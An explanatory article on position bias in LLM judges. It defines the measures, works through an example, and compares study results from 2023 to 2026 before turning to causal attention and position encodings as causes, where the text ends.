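# Position bias in LLM judges and random placement of the answers they compare

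## What is position bias in an LLM judge, and how is it measured?

An LLM judge is a large language model that assesses answers from other models or from people. Usually, the judge receives a question and two answers in one prompt and has to name the better answer. Position bias is a judge's systematic tendency to favour an answer because of its slot, meaning its place in the prompt, such as first or second. Swapping the two answers may therefore change the verdict, even though their text stays the same.

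People who run such comparisons usually either assign the answers to the two slots at random (random placement) or show the judge every pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time (both-order judging). The effect of either method depends on the kind of order dependence the judge has, and common measures of that dependence can give very different results for the same judge.

### Judges and how people use them

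Most of what people ask a chatbot has no reference answer, so a simple program can't grade the replies, and human raters are slow and costly. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed using strong language models in place of human raters. On MT-bench, their set of 80 two-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of first-turn verdicts where neither side declared a tie, compared with 81% agreement between two humans.

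LLM judges now have two main uses, both widespread according to Yagubyan (2026) in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. They compare systems for benchmarks and public leaderboards, and they supply reward signals for training. In training, a model produces answers, the judge's preferences become a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A verdict that depends on the order of the answers can therefore make a published benchmark number wrong or carry the error into the next model's behaviour. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts position bias among the problems that reward designers have to solve.

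In pairwise judging, the prompt contains two candidates (the answers being compared) and the judge picks the better one, often with a tie as a third option. In pointwise judging, the prompt contains one candidate and the judge gives it a score, say from 1 to 10. In list judging, the prompt contains three or more candidates and the judge picks the best one or ranks them.

The number of possible pairs in pairwise judging grows with the square of the number of systems, from 45 pairs for 10 systems to 1,225 for 50. Pointwise scoring needs fewer judgments, but Zheng and colleagues warned that the scores may be too coarse to separate answers of similar quality and probably shift more when the judge model is replaced. The two formats can also disagree. Yagubyan had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers, and the models often named a winner even though their own average scores for the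 two answers were only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale. When answers are this close, the order in which they appear could decide the winner.

Pointwise judging puts only one candidate in the prompt, so candidate order cannot affect the result, and *Split and Merge* (2023) excludes it for that reason. But pointwise judges can show a related bias toward score options in certain positions in the rubric. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested this by rearranging the options in a five-point rubric. A judge unaffected by their order would choose each position 20% of the time. The judges tested deviated from that rate, and in different directions.

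Order is a bigger problem when a judge compares a list of candidates, because the number of possible orders grows quickly with the length of the list. Three candidates can be arranged in six orders, and ten in more than three million. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, therefore used only as many orders as there were candidates, chosen so that each candidate appeared in each position exactly once.

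### The first reports

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot, to 80 questions with those of ChatGPT and of Alpaca-13B, a weaker open model. GPT-4 and ChatGPT served as judges and scored the two answers in each comparison in one prompt. The prompt, taken from earlier work, already included an instruction not to let the order of the answers affect the judgment.

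| Judge | Vicuna-13B's opponent | Vicuna wins when first | Vicuna wins when second | Results that changed after a swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 42 of 80 |

With ChatGPT as judge, listing Vicuna second was enough for it to beat ChatGPT on 66 of the 80 questions. ChatGPT leaned towards the second slot, while GPT-4 leaned towards the first. GPT-4's verdicts hardly changed when Vicuna was compared with Alpaca, where the difference in quality was larger. Swapping the order changed four results in that comparison, but Vicuna's win rate was 92.5% both times because any wins it lost were offset by wins it gained on other questions.

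To make the test harder, Zheng and colleagues called GPT-3.5 twice on each first-turn MT-bench question, so that the two answers differed only through random sampling. They then asked three judges to compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65.0% of the questions, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured the first slot on 75.0% of the questions and the second on none. The answers were so similar that people could not always tell them apart, so these figures are near the worst one would see in practice.

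When the researchers renamed the two assistants in that experiment's prompt, Claude-v1's rate of favouring the first slot fell from 75.0% to 11.2%, and its rate for the second rose from zero to 28.7%. Much of its apparent bias toward the first slot was a bias toward the name "Assistant A". Swapping the answers while leaving the labels in place cannot separate the effect of position from the effect of the label.

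### Noise, flips and a net preference

An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt because language models usually draw their words at random from a probability distribution. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness in principle, but small numerical differences on the provider's servers can still alter the output. An order flip, by contrast, occurs when swapping two candidates changes which one the judge prefers. A judge has a net preference for one slot if, across many verdicts, more of its flips favor that slot than the other.

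*JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a study built on seven political science replications, reports all three quantities for one model. The model chose the same winner on 98.6% of 493 identical repeats. Swapping the order changed the winner on 8.8% of pairs in one of its studies and 8.5% in another. Random variation alone would produce flips on roughly 1.4% of swaps, so it explains only a small part of those flips. Although the flip rates were nearly equal, the model favoured the second slot by 0.036 on the probability scale in one study and showed almost no net preference (0.003) in the other. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, likewise warns that a low net score does not mean that verdicts survive a swap.

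A judge can give nearly the same verdicts on every run and still have a strong position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had a test–retest reliability of 0.992 (1 would mean perfect agreement between runs) and the strongest slot preference of their 21 judges. They note that a judge that always picked the first slot would repeat itself perfectly. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, give more recent figures from comparisons that users of the website Chatbot Arena had voted on. They ran each judge three times on 500 of these, in both orders. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same combined verdict all three times on all 500, but its two orders agreed on only 85.8% of the full set of 4,000. Claude Opus 5.5 repeated its combined verdict across all three runs less often (86.8%), but its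 two orders agreed more often (89.4%).

When a study shuffles the order of the answers between repeats, the variation in its verdicts combines random noise with position bias. Yagubyan ran each comparison 50 times, with the two answers in random order, and found that on average 13.6% of verdicts departed from the majority. That figure isn't a measure of noise alone, because it also includes the effects of position, in unknown proportion.

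### The measures

Repetition stability is the measure of noise. Shi and colleagues define it as follows, for prompts that stay exactly the same, order included:

repetition stability = average over all prompts of (count of the most frequent verdict ÷ number of repeats)

A value of 1 means that the judge never changed its verdict. The score for random guessing depends on the number of repeats. With two options and three repeats, the number that Shi and colleagues used, a judge that flips a fair coin would average 0.75, because it would give the same verdict all three times in a quarter of cases and split two to one in the rest. With 50 repeats, it would average about 0.56. The values above 0.85 that they report for most capable judges are good, but closer to chance than they appear. They treat stability as a precondition for measuring position bias, because if a judge's verdicts vary on identical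 prompts, its verdicts after a swap are little evidence about the effect of order.

Suppose a judge sees *N* pairs of candidates, X and Y, each in both orders. Leaving ties aside, each pair has four possible outcomes: the judge prefers X both times (XX), prefers Y both times (YY), picks the first slot both times (FF) or picks the second slot both times (SS). XX, YY, FF and SS also denote the number of pairs with each outcome. The FF and SS pairs are the order flips.

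position consistency = (XX + YY) ÷ *N*

The flip rate is one minus this. Wang and colleagues' conflict rate is the same measure, except that it also counts a change from a win to a tie.

Without ties, a coin-flipping judge has a position consistency of 50%. Allowing ties changes this chance level, so *mimeo* (2026), a study of AI agent skills compiled from experts' public writings, does not compare its judges with 50%. If a judge ignores the content and returns "X", "Y" or "tie" at random with equal probability, its verdicts in the two orders agree on 33% of pairs. If it instead returns "tie" 80% of the time and splits the rest evenly, they agree on 66%. A judge that always returns "tie" is 100% consistent, but its verdicts are useless for telling which answer is better.

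net slot preference = (first-slot picks − second-slot picks) ÷ all verdicts = (FF − SS) ÷ *N*

The second form holds when there are no ties. When the judge prefers the same candidate in both orders, it picks each slot once. Those picks cancel in the subtraction, leaving only the pairs where the judge's preference changes with the order.

Papers report this number on different scales, so their figures have to be converted before they can be compared. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) gives the share of first-slot picks over both orders, which should be 0.50 without position bias, and found values ranging from 0.13 to about 0.80 across set-ups. Norman and colleagues give the absolute difference between that share and 0.5. Their 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B would be 0.384 on the scale used here if none of its verdicts were ties.

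Preference fairness is the version that Shi and colleagues introduced. They multiply the number of second-slot flips by the share of all flips that went to the second slot, and subtract the same product for the first slot:

raw score = SS × SS ÷ (FF + SS) − FF × FF ÷ (FF + SS)

After rescaling, preference fairness runs from −1 (the judge flips on every pair, always to the first slot) to +1 (always to the second), with 0 as fair. At least for pairs, the weighting adds no information, because the expression simplifies to SS − FF. Without ties, preference fairness is therefore the net slot preference with the opposite sign. The two measures differ when the judge calls a tie in one order and picks a winner in the other. Preference fairness counts such a pair as a full flip, while net slot preference counts it as half of one.

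Consistent accuracy needs pairs for which somebody knows the correct answer. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) describes it as standard practice for judges:

consistent accuracy = (pairs on which the judge picks the correct candidate in both orders) ÷ *N*

Consistent accuracy, the share of pairs a judge gets right in both orders, is a demanding measure, and people misread its low values. A judge that flips a fair coin scores 25%, while one that always picks the first slot is right in exactly one order on every pair and scores 0%. If a judge ignores the content and picks the first slot with probability *q* each time, its consistent accuracy is *q* × (1 − *q*), which peaks at 25% and falls to 16% for *q* = 0.8. A score below 25% can therefore come from a strong slot habit alone, even if the judge does not prefer wrong answers. Ordinary accuracy over both orders hides this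 habit, since a judge that always picks the first slot scores 50%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) notes this about its own pooled preference rates.

### A worked example

Suppose Judge P compares X and Y on 100 questions, in both orders. It prefers X both times on 40 questions and Y both times on 20. On another 35 it picks whichever answer comes first, and on the remaining 5 whichever comes second. These last two rates, 35% and 5%, are similar to the 30.0% and 5.0% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 on near-identical answers.

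If X always stands first, it wins the 40 questions on which P prefers it regardless of order, plus the 35 on which P picks whichever answer comes first, for a total of 75%. If X always stands second, it wins the same 40 plus the 5 on which P picks whichever answer comes second, or 45%. An evaluator who ran only one order would report either a clear win or a narrow loss for X, and could not detect the bias from the verdicts. The average over both orders is 60%. The 30-point gap between 75% and 45% equals the net slot preference, 35 minus 5.

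Judge Q gives the same consistent verdicts, 40 for X and 20 for Y, but its 40 flips divide evenly, 20 to each slot. X now wins 60% when it stands first and 60% when it stands second. Here are both judges next to the two artificial ones from above, on the assumption that X is the correct choice on every question:

| Judge | Position consistency | Net slot preference | Accuracy averaged over both orders | Consistent accuracy |
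| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge P | 60% | 30 points | 60% | 40% |
| Judge Q | 60% | 0 | 60% | 40% |
| Fair coin (expected) | 50% | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first slot | 0% | 100 points | 50% | 0% |

P and Q differ only in net slot preference. Position consistency alone does not distinguish them, and net slot preference alone makes Q look unaffected by order. If a leaderboard shows every pair in a single fixed order, P can move X's win rate by 30 points, while Q does not move it. But P and Q are equally unreliable for deciding which of two particular answers is better, because each judge's verdict depends on the order for 40 of the 100 questions.

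Each flip in the table gives X one win and one loss, so X's average win rate is its 40 consistent wins plus half of the 40 flips, or 60%. An evaluator who counts each flip as a tie worth half a point gets the same result. The average therefore doesn't show whether the judge flipped on those 40 questions or considered the answers equally good.

### Tests with two identical answers

Another way to look for a slot preference is to give the judge the same answer in both slots. Because the answers are identical, any preference has to come from the slot, its label or noise. The test takes little effort and doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

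Zheng and colleagues ran this test in 2023 and found that their judges always returned a tie. Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of identical answers, with ties allowed, and subtracted the share of second-slot picks from the share of first-slot picks. No judge exceeded 0.04, or two pairs in 50, and Soumik called position bias negligible. That conclusion is too broad, because the test measures only net slot preference, and only for duplicates. On ordinary MT-bench pairs, one of the same judges, Claude Sonnet 4, had ties on 32.8% of comparisons when a disagreement between the two orders counted as a tie. Some of those were ties in both orders, but Soumik attributes much of the total to verdicts that changed with the order. He calls this tendency to reverse a verdict after a swap "position sensitivity" and reserves "position bias" for what he measures on identical answers.

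*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) examines more closely how much passing this test shows about a judge. The term comes from light sensors, which produce a small current even in complete darkness. In a judge, dark current is any verdict other than a tie on two identical answers. In the main experiment, two judges, each with a neutral and a stricter instruction, saw 102 duplicated answers from the benchmark RewardBench 2, and none of the four combinations produced a false preference. Two more judges later saw the same items. Three of those four combinations also produced no false preferences, while gpt-oss-120b under the neutral instruction produced two, both for the first slot. Two verdicts are too few to establish a slot preference. Even zero out of 102 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, by the paper's 95% bound.

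A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that a judge can pass the duplicate test and still have position bias. Llama-3.1-8B correctly returned a tie on all 40 pairs of identical, non-blank answers. The researchers then gave it 60 pairs of answers that differed in wording but met the same items on a checklist, and it picked the same slot in both orders on 58 of them. Qwen2.5-14B also made no errors on the duplicate test, but picked the same slot in both orders on 32 of the 60 pairs. The experiment used ten synthetic tasks, and nobody independently checked that the paired answers were equally good. The missing check matters little for the slot effect, because a difference in quality should have led the judge to pick the same answer in both orders, rather than the same slot.

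The likely explanation is that a judge can recognise two identical answers and call a tie without having to choose between different answers of similar merit. In the 2023 results, the judges that tied on exact copies favoured the first slot on up to 75.0% of near-copies. Forbidding ties makes the test more direct, because the judge must then pick a slot when the content gives it no reason to prefer either. But the test still doesn't show how often position bias would outweigh a real difference between answers.

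Judges do not always show a slot preference when two different answers are equally good, either. Usami and colleagues also built 96 pairs of short, differently written programs and checked every permitted input to confirm that both programs in a pair gave the same output. Three other judges, told to ignore style, length and efficiency, called every pair a tie in both orders. Judges may find it easier to recognise that two programs are equally correct on a defined set of inputs than that two pieces of prose are equally good. But the judges, the instructions and the material all changed at once, so the experiment cannot show which change removed the effect.

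## How large is position bias in recent judges?

Swapping the order of two different answers changes about 10% to 90% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the task. The low figures come mostly from strong models comparing chatbot answers, and the highest comes from a small model comparing news summaries. Judges' net preference for one slot also varies widely, and some favor the first slot on one task and the second on another. This variation is why studies published in 2026 could disagree about whether position bias still matters.

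### Judges from 2023 and 2024

Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on two benchmarks. On MT-bench, each judge compared the answers of 30 models with those of Vicuna-13B and had to pick a winner. On DevBench, a set of software development tasks, each judge compared the work of 10 models with a human's and could also declare a tie. Every pair appeared in both orders, for a total of 7,040 prompts per judge and more than 100,000 judgments overall (the abstract says over 150,000).

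Position consistency on MT-bench ranged from 57% for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro to 82% for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On DevBench it ranged from 23% for Claude 3 Haiku to 89% for Llama 3.3 70B. The DevBench range excludes Gemini 1.5 Flash, which failed to return a usable verdict on 96% of the prompts.

The direction of the bias was less stable than its size. Gemini 1.0 Pro favoured the second slot by 30 points on MT-bench and the first slot by 5 points on DevBench. GPT-4 was almost neutral on MT-bench but favoured the first slot by 13 points on DevBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was neutral on MT-bench but favoured the second slot by 22 points on DevBench. A judge's slot preference on one benchmark therefore poorly predicts its preference on another. Consistency also varied by task within a benchmark. GPT-4o was more consistent than GPT-4 on MT-bench's coding questions and less consistent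 on the others.

Four of the judges were also asked to pick the best of three answers. GPT-4o gave the same verdict in every order tested for 68% of these lists, compared with 76% of pairs. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 34% and 70%. Some of this drop is expected because three verdicts, one for each order, have to match instead of two. A judge choosing at random among three answers would give three matching verdicts only 11% of the time.

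The strongest pattern in the data is that judges are more consistent when one answer is clearly better. Shi and colleagues measured the difference in quality from the judges' own verdicts:

win rate = (pairs won in both orders + ½ × pairs tied in both orders + ½ × pairs with changed verdicts) ÷ *N*

quality gap = distance of the win rate from ½

Position consistency rose steadily with this quality gap, but the way the gap is calculated would produce some connection even if real quality played no role. A judge that flips on every pair gives each side a win rate of exactly ½, so its quality gap is zero however different the answers are. More generally, the gap cannot exceed half the position consistency, so a gap of 0.4 requires consistency on at least 80% of pairs.

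There is better evidence that quality affects position bias. In the 2023 test by Wang and colleagues, swapping the answers changed far fewer of GPT-4's results when the two models differed more in quality. Shi and colleagues also found that at most three of the 15 judges departed from the most common verdict on more than half of the MT-bench items, and that eight or more did so on fewer than 2%. On the hardest items, the judges disagreed with one another, the answers were closely matched, and most of the judges showed position bias.

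Length was only weakly related to position bias. In a regression that added and dropped variables according to how much they improved the fit, the judge's model family, the candidate model and the task type predicted position consistency, but length did not. The average length of the answers helped slightly to predict which slot a judge favoured. Because the regression used averages, it could have missed an effect confined to unusually long pairs.

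### Four conflicting results from 2026

Soumik's test with identical answers gave the most reassuring of the four results, with no net slot preference above 0.04. He ran it between April and June 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B as judges. He suggests that better instruction tuning has made the bias negligible.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, is at the other extreme. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested it and two other judges on pairs of machine-written news summaries from the SummEval dataset, showing each pair in both orders. The judges answered with a single letter for the first summary, the second or a tie. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It picked the second slot both times on 794 of them and the first slot both times on just one. If these counts cover the study's sample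 of 1,000 pairs, its verdict stayed the same on only about 9% when the order was swapped. GPT-4o-mini also leaned towards the second slot (273 pairs against 27). DeepSeek V4 Flash's verdict depended on the order for only 142 pairs, and its lean was much weaker (68 against 38).

The same study estimates slot preference with a statistical model that separates it from the content of the summaries. For a pair X and Y, the log-odds that the judge prefers X are:

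with X first: 2θ + 2β

with X second: 2θ − 2β

Here θ is how strongly the judge favours X on content, and β is its pull towards the first slot. Results from one order give only the sum of θ and β, so they can't separate the effect of a good answer from that of a favourable slot. With both orders, subtracting the second line from the first leaves 4β. The estimates of β were −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, though the DeepSeek estimate is compatible with zero. For two equally good summaries (θ = 0), these estimates imply odds of about 110 to 1, 3 to 1 and 5 to 4 in favour of the second slot. The model gives each judge one β for all pairs, which is a strong assumption given how much slot preferences changed between tasks in the work of Shi and colleagues.

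Larger and newer models also showed position bias when *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them. Each pair contained two versions of the same chatbot answer, with an advertisement for the same product placed differently in each. The judge answered six questions about each pair in one response, including which version reads more smoothly, which makes the advertisement easier to notice, and which is better overall. The study covered 1,548 pairs with the advertisement labelled as sponsored and another 1,548 without the label.

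On average, 31.4% of verdicts changed when the answers were swapped, including changes between a winner and a tie. Even the most stable judge, Grok 4.1, changed 24.4% of its verdicts. The following table covers only the question about overall preference, where the judges called a tie at most 4.4% of the time, so nearly all of the changes there must be from one answer to the other.

| Judge | Verdicts changed, labelled / unlabelled | First-slot share of non-tie verdicts, labelled / unlabelled |
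| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% / 23% | 49% / 49% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% / 23% | 47% / 48% |
| Grok 4.1 | 18% / 26% | 47% / 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% / 27% | 42% / 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28% / 33% | 37% / 35% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32% / 43% | 54% / 59% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 33% / 42% | 39% / 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40% / 45% | 36% / 37% |

Six of the eight judges leaned towards the second slot and Llama 4 Maverick towards the first. GPT-5.4 had no clear lean on this question, although its order effect was statistically clear in 7 of the 12 combinations of question and labelling. Like Judge Q's verdicts in the worked example, its verdicts on overall preference changed with the order fairly often, but the flips towards each slot roughly cancelled. Human annotators who compared the same kinds of pairs chose the left-hand version in about 51% of their non-tie judgments, so the material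 itself doesn't bias readers towards one side.

*PRIMEAPE* covers more ordinary material, 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages, with separate verdicts on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Across 12 judges, the average net slot preference was 0.14 towards the first slot, and 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same when the answers were swapped. Another 19.2% reversed, because judges picked the first slot in both orders on 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in both on 4.2%. In the remaining 16.0%, a winner in one order became a tie in the other.

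Hardly any of the judges have a bias close to the average of 0.14. Seven, all small or from older model generations, favour the first slot by 0.13 to 0.48, with an average of about 0.25. They include Qwen2.5-7B (0.48), three Llama models and GPT-4o-mini. The other five have biases between −0.07 and 0.01.

| Judge | Net slot preference (positive = first slot) | Verdicts that survived a swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
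| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.01 | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.01 | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.01 | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 83.2% |

Qwen3-32B would look unbiased on net slot preference alone, yet almost a third of its verdicts changed.

### Why the studies disagree

Soumik's use of identical answers explains much of the gap between his conclusion and the others, as his own results on ordinary pairs show. He also ran the five judges on 400 MT-bench pairs, once in a single order and once in both orders, recording a tie whenever the verdicts from the two orders disagreed. GPT-4o's tie rate rose from 4% to 21%. If the first of the two calls gave the same verdicts as the single-order run, GPT-4o must have changed its verdict on roughly 18% to 21% of pairs. The same calculation gives 13% to 17% for Llama 3.3 70B, 11% to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9% to 13% for Gemini 2.5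 Flash. For Claude Sonnet 4 the range is too wide to be useful (8% to 33%) because it called many ties in the single-order run.

Those verdict counts also hint at a net preference for the first slot. For all five judges, the verdicts that turned into ties had gone to the first slot more often than to the second: 34 against 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, and 48 against 30 for GPT-4o. Out of 400 pairs, this suggests a lean of about 2 to 7 percentage points. Soumik was probably right that these judges' net preference is small on MT-bench, but their verdicts change too often to call the bias "negligible".

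Three of Soumik's judges also appear in *PRIMEAPE*. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have almost no net slot preference in either study, but Llama 3.3 70B favours the first slot by 0.19 in *PRIMEAPE*, at least 0.15 more than it did on Soumik's identical answers. So the duplicate test can miss a net preference as well as flips.

All four studies offered a tie option, so it cannot explain the conflict. But judges that readily call a tie on duplicates rarely do so on different answers. Ai and colleagues told their judges to choose a tie when uncertain, but the judges still named an overall winner at least 95% of the time. In Soumik's MT-bench sample, people called a tie on 24% of pairs, while four of the five judges did so on 3% or 4%. Even a judge that often calls ties can be inconsistent. Llama 4 Maverick called a tie 72% of the time when asked which of two versions with a labelled advertisement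 better preserved the answer's usefulness, but 33% of its verdicts still changed after a swap.

Prompt format is harder to rule out. Zhang and colleagues had the judges answer with only a letter and no reasoning, which may have made Claude Haiku 4.5 worse. The format can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V4 Flash received the same prompt and pairs and had less than a sixth as many order-dependent verdicts. A proper test would run Claude Haiku 4.5 on those summaries with several prompts, which this study did not do.

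Soumik offers some evidence on whether reasoning reduces position bias. He compared a minimal prompt with a longer one that asked for scores on five criteria and step-by-step analysis, using both orders each time. Claude Sonnet 4's ties fell from 33% to 12%, and he concludes that the longer prompt makes verdicts more consistent across orders. His counts don't support this well. When Claude judged the answers in only one order, step-by-step analysis alone cut its ties from 24% to 4%, about as large a drop, so it may simply have stopped calling ties. When both orders were used, the longer prompt produced more ties for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and the same number for GPT-4o.

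Model size matters less than the *PRIMEAPE* results might suggest. The three smallest judges there have some of the strongest slot preferences, and Norman and colleagues found the strongest preference among their 21 judges in Qwen 3 8B. But Qwen3-32B has almost no net preference, while the larger and older Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B favour the first slot by 0.24 and 0.13. New, large models can be biased too. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all leaned clearly towards the second slot in the advertisement study.

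The question the judge is asked makes a bigger difference. The cleanest evidence comes from Ai and colleagues, whose judges answered all six questions about a pair in the same response, so the model, prompt and pairs were the same for each question. With labelled advertisements, GPT-5.4 changed 13% of its verdicts on which version reads more smoothly and 52% on which advertisement it would be more likely to click. Averaged over the eight judges, the click question had the highest rate of change (42% with labels and 44% without), and the question about which advertisement is easier to notice had the lowest (22% and 27%). Noticeability depends on something visible in the text, whereas a language model has much less to go on when it has to say which advertisement it would click.

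*PRIMEAPE* shows a similar though smaller effect, with an average first-slot preference of 0.20 for relevance and 0.06 for naturalness. The preference was about 0.20 in English, Norwegian and Spanish, and 0.07 to 0.09 in Hindi, Yoruba and French. The differences between languages are less informative than those between criteria. Every pair received a verdict on all five criteria, but the English part contains many additional questions and answers from older models.

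The direction of the bias can reverse from one task to another. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first slot by 0.16 in *PRIMEAPE* but the second by about 0.25 on the news summaries of Zhang and colleagues. Averaging the two results would make the model look nearly neutral, although it has a clear preference in both datasets.

The evidence best supports the view that order matters most when the answers are close or the question gives the judge little to decide on, and that models also differ widely. The advertisement study combined nearly identical answers with some very subjective questions, so its high rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary chatbot comparisons. The duplicate test understates the bias in those comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 remains an outlier. Claude 3 Haiku also strongly favored the second slot on DevBench, which may suggest a pattern in Anthropic's smaller models, but two models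 on two different tasks are weak evidence for one.

### What swapping did for agreement with humans

Soumik also tested whether judges agreed more with human labels when they judged each pair in both orders and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. The results differ sharply between his two benchmarks. One of them, LLMBar, consists of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal.

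| Judge | MT-bench, one order | MT-bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

The gains on MT-bench were small, 0.7 to 4.7 points, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash's was statistically significant before correction for the number of comparisons. On LLMBar, agreement fell for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points, and three of those losses remained significant after correction.

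Most of the contrast comes from how the study scores ties. People called a tie on about a quarter of the MT-bench pairs, so a judge that turns an unstable verdict into a tie has a fair chance of matching them. On LLMBar one answer is always better, so a tie is always wrong. The both-order figures for LLMBar therefore measure consistent accuracy, the share of pairs a judge gets right in both orders, which cannot be higher than its accuracy in either order alone. Soumik advises against swapping on such data because it discards correct verdicts, but those verdicts were correct in only one order, and an evaluator who ran only the other order would not have obtained them.

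The LLMBar losses also measure position bias. GPT-4o's drop of 11.1 points implies that it chose the better answer in only one of the two orders on at least about one pair in nine. Order can therefore outweigh a real difference in quality, at least when the worse answer is designed to look attractive.

### Which frontier models have been tested

Soumik's judges date from 2025 or earlier. The newest judge in *PRIMEAPE* is GPT-5, although its researchers used later models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to help prepare the paper. Ai and colleagues cover the most 2026 models. Their eight judges include GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but they tested them all on a single, unusual task.

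Han and Kim tested Claude Opus 5.5 on Chatbot Arena comparisons, which are much closer to how people normally use judges. It gave the same verdict in both orders 89.4% of the time, so about one verdict in ten still depended on which answer came first. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement in *PRIMEAPE* was slightly lower, at 87.4%, but the two studies used different questions, answers and prompts, so the difference is not good evidence of progress.

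## Why would a model prefer an answer because of where it appears?

The order of two answers can affect a judge's verdict because language models process text in sequence, so swapping the answers changes the computation that produces the verdict. It is much harder to explain why a particular judge leans towards the first answer or the second. Some known causes create a bias towards the first and others towards the second, and most of the direct evidence comes from small or open models.

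### Causal attention

A language model splits its prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every token take in information from other tokens, in proportion to weights the model computes. Nearly all current language models use causal attention. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, this means a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Models learn by predicting the next token, which would be pointless if they could already see that token.

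Suppose a judge's prompt contains a question, then answer X, then answer Y. The model builds its representation of X from only the question and X. When it reaches Y, it can also draw on X, so its representation of Y may already reflect a comparison, such as that Y leaves out a step that X included. The verdict comes last and draws on both representations. If Y comes first instead, the model processes Y without X and can draw on Y when it processes X. The architecture doesn't guarantee that both orders will produce the same verdict.

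Causal attention also gives early text more routes to the verdict, because early tokens influence it directly and through every later token that has drawn on them. A toy calculation shows the effect. Take four tokens that stand for the question, the first answer, the second answer and the verdict, and let each token spread its attention evenly over itself and everything before it. The verdict then depends on the four original tokens in these proportions:

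| Layers | Question | First answer | Second answer | Verdict token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| 3 | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |

After three layers the first answer has about three times the weight of the second, although no layer favours it. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result for simplified networks that consist of attention alone. As layers are added, the weight on everything except the first token shrinks towards zero. They also trained small networks of this kind to find a match among eight items. Although the match was equally likely to be in any position during training, the networks developed a bias towards early items, which was stronger in deeper networks.

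Causal attention on its own therefore predicts a lean towards the first slot, but the inference from attention to verdicts is weak. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) points out that attention weights show how information is routed, not how much a token changes the final output. Even if the first answer does have more influence on the verdict, that influence could count against it if the answer contains an error.

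### Position encodings

Most models also receive explicit information about where each token stands. The most popular method, rotary position encoding, rotates the vectors that attention compares, by an angle proportional to each token's position. The raw attention score between token *i* and an earlier token *j* then depends on the distance between them:

score(*i*, *j*) = *q*ᵢ · *R*(*i* − *j*) · *k*ⱼ

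Here *q*ᵢ is the vector used to search for text relevant to token *i*, *k*ⱼ is the vector used to match token *j* to such searches, and *R* is the rotation. Under some simplifying assumptions, Wu and colleagues show that attention declines with distance. The second answer is closer to the verdict, so position encodings should bias the judge towards the second slot.

This pull may be weak over the length of a normal answer. Their main analysis covers the slowest rotation, which is about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, or 0.05 radians (roughly 3 degrees) over 500 tokens. Faster-rotating parts of the vectors are more sensitive to distance, but their combined effect is harder to analyse.

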